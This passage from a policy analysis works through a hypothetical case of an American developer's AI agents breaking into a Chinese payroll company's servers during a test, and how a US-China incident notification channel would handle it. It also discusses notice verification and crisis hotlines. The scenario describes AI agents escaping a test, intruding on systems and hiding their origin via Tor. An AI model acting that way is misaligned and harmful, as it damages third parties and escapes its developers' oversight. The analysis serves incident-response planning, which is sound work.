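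### The Hangzhou breach, hour by hour

Suppose the IAPS channel exists and the agents enter at 2 a.m. on a Saturday in Beijing, which is early Friday afternoon in Washington. The times below are invented, but several of the delays come from real cases.

| Hour | Beijing time | What should happen | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sat 02:00 | The agents enter the servers | Nobody knows |
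| 6 | Sat 08:00 | The payroll company sees strange commands | Staff assume that criminals are responsible |
| 10 | Sat 12:00 | The company tells the CAC | It may have no duty to report if the damage is small |
| 24 | Sun 02:00 | A monitor alerts the American developer | Engineers may take the activity for part of the test, as OpenAI's did in June |
| 30 | Sun 08:00 | The developer understands and calls CAISI | Lawyers may want a complete account first, and it is Saturday evening in Washington |
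| 33 | Sun 11:00 | Officials decide whether the event qualifies | One company's servers do not need a large-scale response |
| 36 | Sun 14:00 | The State Department sends the notice | Other departments may ask to approve it |
| 38 | Sun 16:00 | China's foreign ministry reads it | The duty officer may wait for instructions |
| 50 | Mon 04:00 | The CAC passes it to the company | The agents may already have finished |

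Under the IAPS definition, officials should stop the notice at hour 33. They could share the lessons at a later routine meeting, but the payroll company would get no help that weekend. The remaining rows show what happens if they send the notice anyway. The 12-hour wait in Beijing matches how long China's foreign ministry took to respond after the 2001 air collision, according to Carla Freeman in War on the Rocks.

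The warning takes 20 hours to get from the developer to the payroll company. If officials had permission in advance to send, acknowledge and forward a standard notice, it might take four hours. Saving 16 hours would matter a lot, because the Hugging Face intrusion lasted only about two days.

But the developer in this example is unusually quick. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face intrusion to connect it to its own models. If the developer here took that long, the notice would reach Hangzhou after 236 hours, and an instant link between the capitals would shorten the wait by only 7%.

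A question from Beijing could start the search sooner. At hour 10 the CAC knows something odd is happening but not who is behind it. It could send CAISI the times and the commands and ask whether any American laboratory recognises them. CAISI could then ask the handful of companies that run such tests to look, 14 hours before the developer's own alert. Beijing would have to word the question as a routine check, or Washington might read it as an accusation. The company's logs also might not point to America. Khalid reports that the agents on the German wiki exchanged notes on Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

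### False and late notices

The payroll company can check part of the sample notice within minutes by searching its own logs for the four addresses. It can also see whether the commands stop when the developer says it has shut down the test. It can't check that the release was accidental or that no other copies exist. The developer could help a little by attaching a hash of its logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them later. If the two sides opened the logs at a joint review, they could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered them since the notice, but not that they were complete when the hash was made.

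Some honest notices will be wrong. A developer might blame its own agents for an intrusion that criminals carried out, and punishing such mistakes would teach people to wait until they were certain. OpenAI waited for a fuller account before telling Australia about the Medicare breach, and the vulnerability stayed open. Numbered updates would let a sender correct the first message without embarrassment. Deliberate lies are harder to deter, because a voluntary channel has no penalties. Recipients can best protect themselves by taking only steps that cause little disruption, such as changing passwords, until a notice is confirmed.

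The undated brief requires a report within 48 hours of the incident. A developer that discovered a breach on the ninth day would already be late, and might decide not to report it. The sample form therefore records both when the event happened and when the developer understood it. A long gap between the two suggests poor monitoring. If the developer understood the event long before the report was sent, that suggests a company or government held the warning back. The joint reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose would be a natural place to examine the reasons for either delay.

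Under MacCarthy and Schonander's principle of parallel action, neither side's conduct depends on the other's, so a government that received a late notice would not delay its own next notice in return. Washington would still have reason to warn Beijing promptly about an American AI agent loose in China, however badly Beijing had behaved the month before, because the agent could cause a crisis for Washington.

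### Keeping the line open in a political crisis

American officials may expect a quick answer on a hotline because Moscow usually gave one. Freeman thinks Beijing sees such messages differently, which would help explain the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days, and that junior officers have little freedom to act on their own.

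Elmgren and Koh hope that the CAC could pass notices to technical staff without first sending them to political superiors. Freeman's account gives reason to doubt this would happen unless China's leaders approved it beforehand. They would only need to let a duty officer confirm that a message has arrived and forward it to the company at risk, neither of which commits Beijing to a position. Any political reply could follow later.

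Routine traffic would also help build the habit of talking that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy want, and Elmgren and Koh expect it to keep the channel working. A daily test message would take little effort. If one side stopped answering, the other would know within a day and could try an embassy or the national cyber response teams before it had anything urgent to report. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly, Mishra and Murphy work, has a project to build a crisis communication system that is hard to knock out. That would protect against equipment failure, which wasn't the problem in 1999 or 2001.

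China could also use the channel as a bargaining chip, as it has done with earlier ones. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally exposed to AI accidents, so that neither gains by closing the channel. They see signs of this in Washington's reaction to Mythos and in Xi's repeated calls for early warning and emergency response. The two governments should still agree in writing that notices will continue if either suspends the wider AI dialogue or the trade talks. Beijing could break that promise, but the breach would be more obvious than when it let the defence telephone link go unused.
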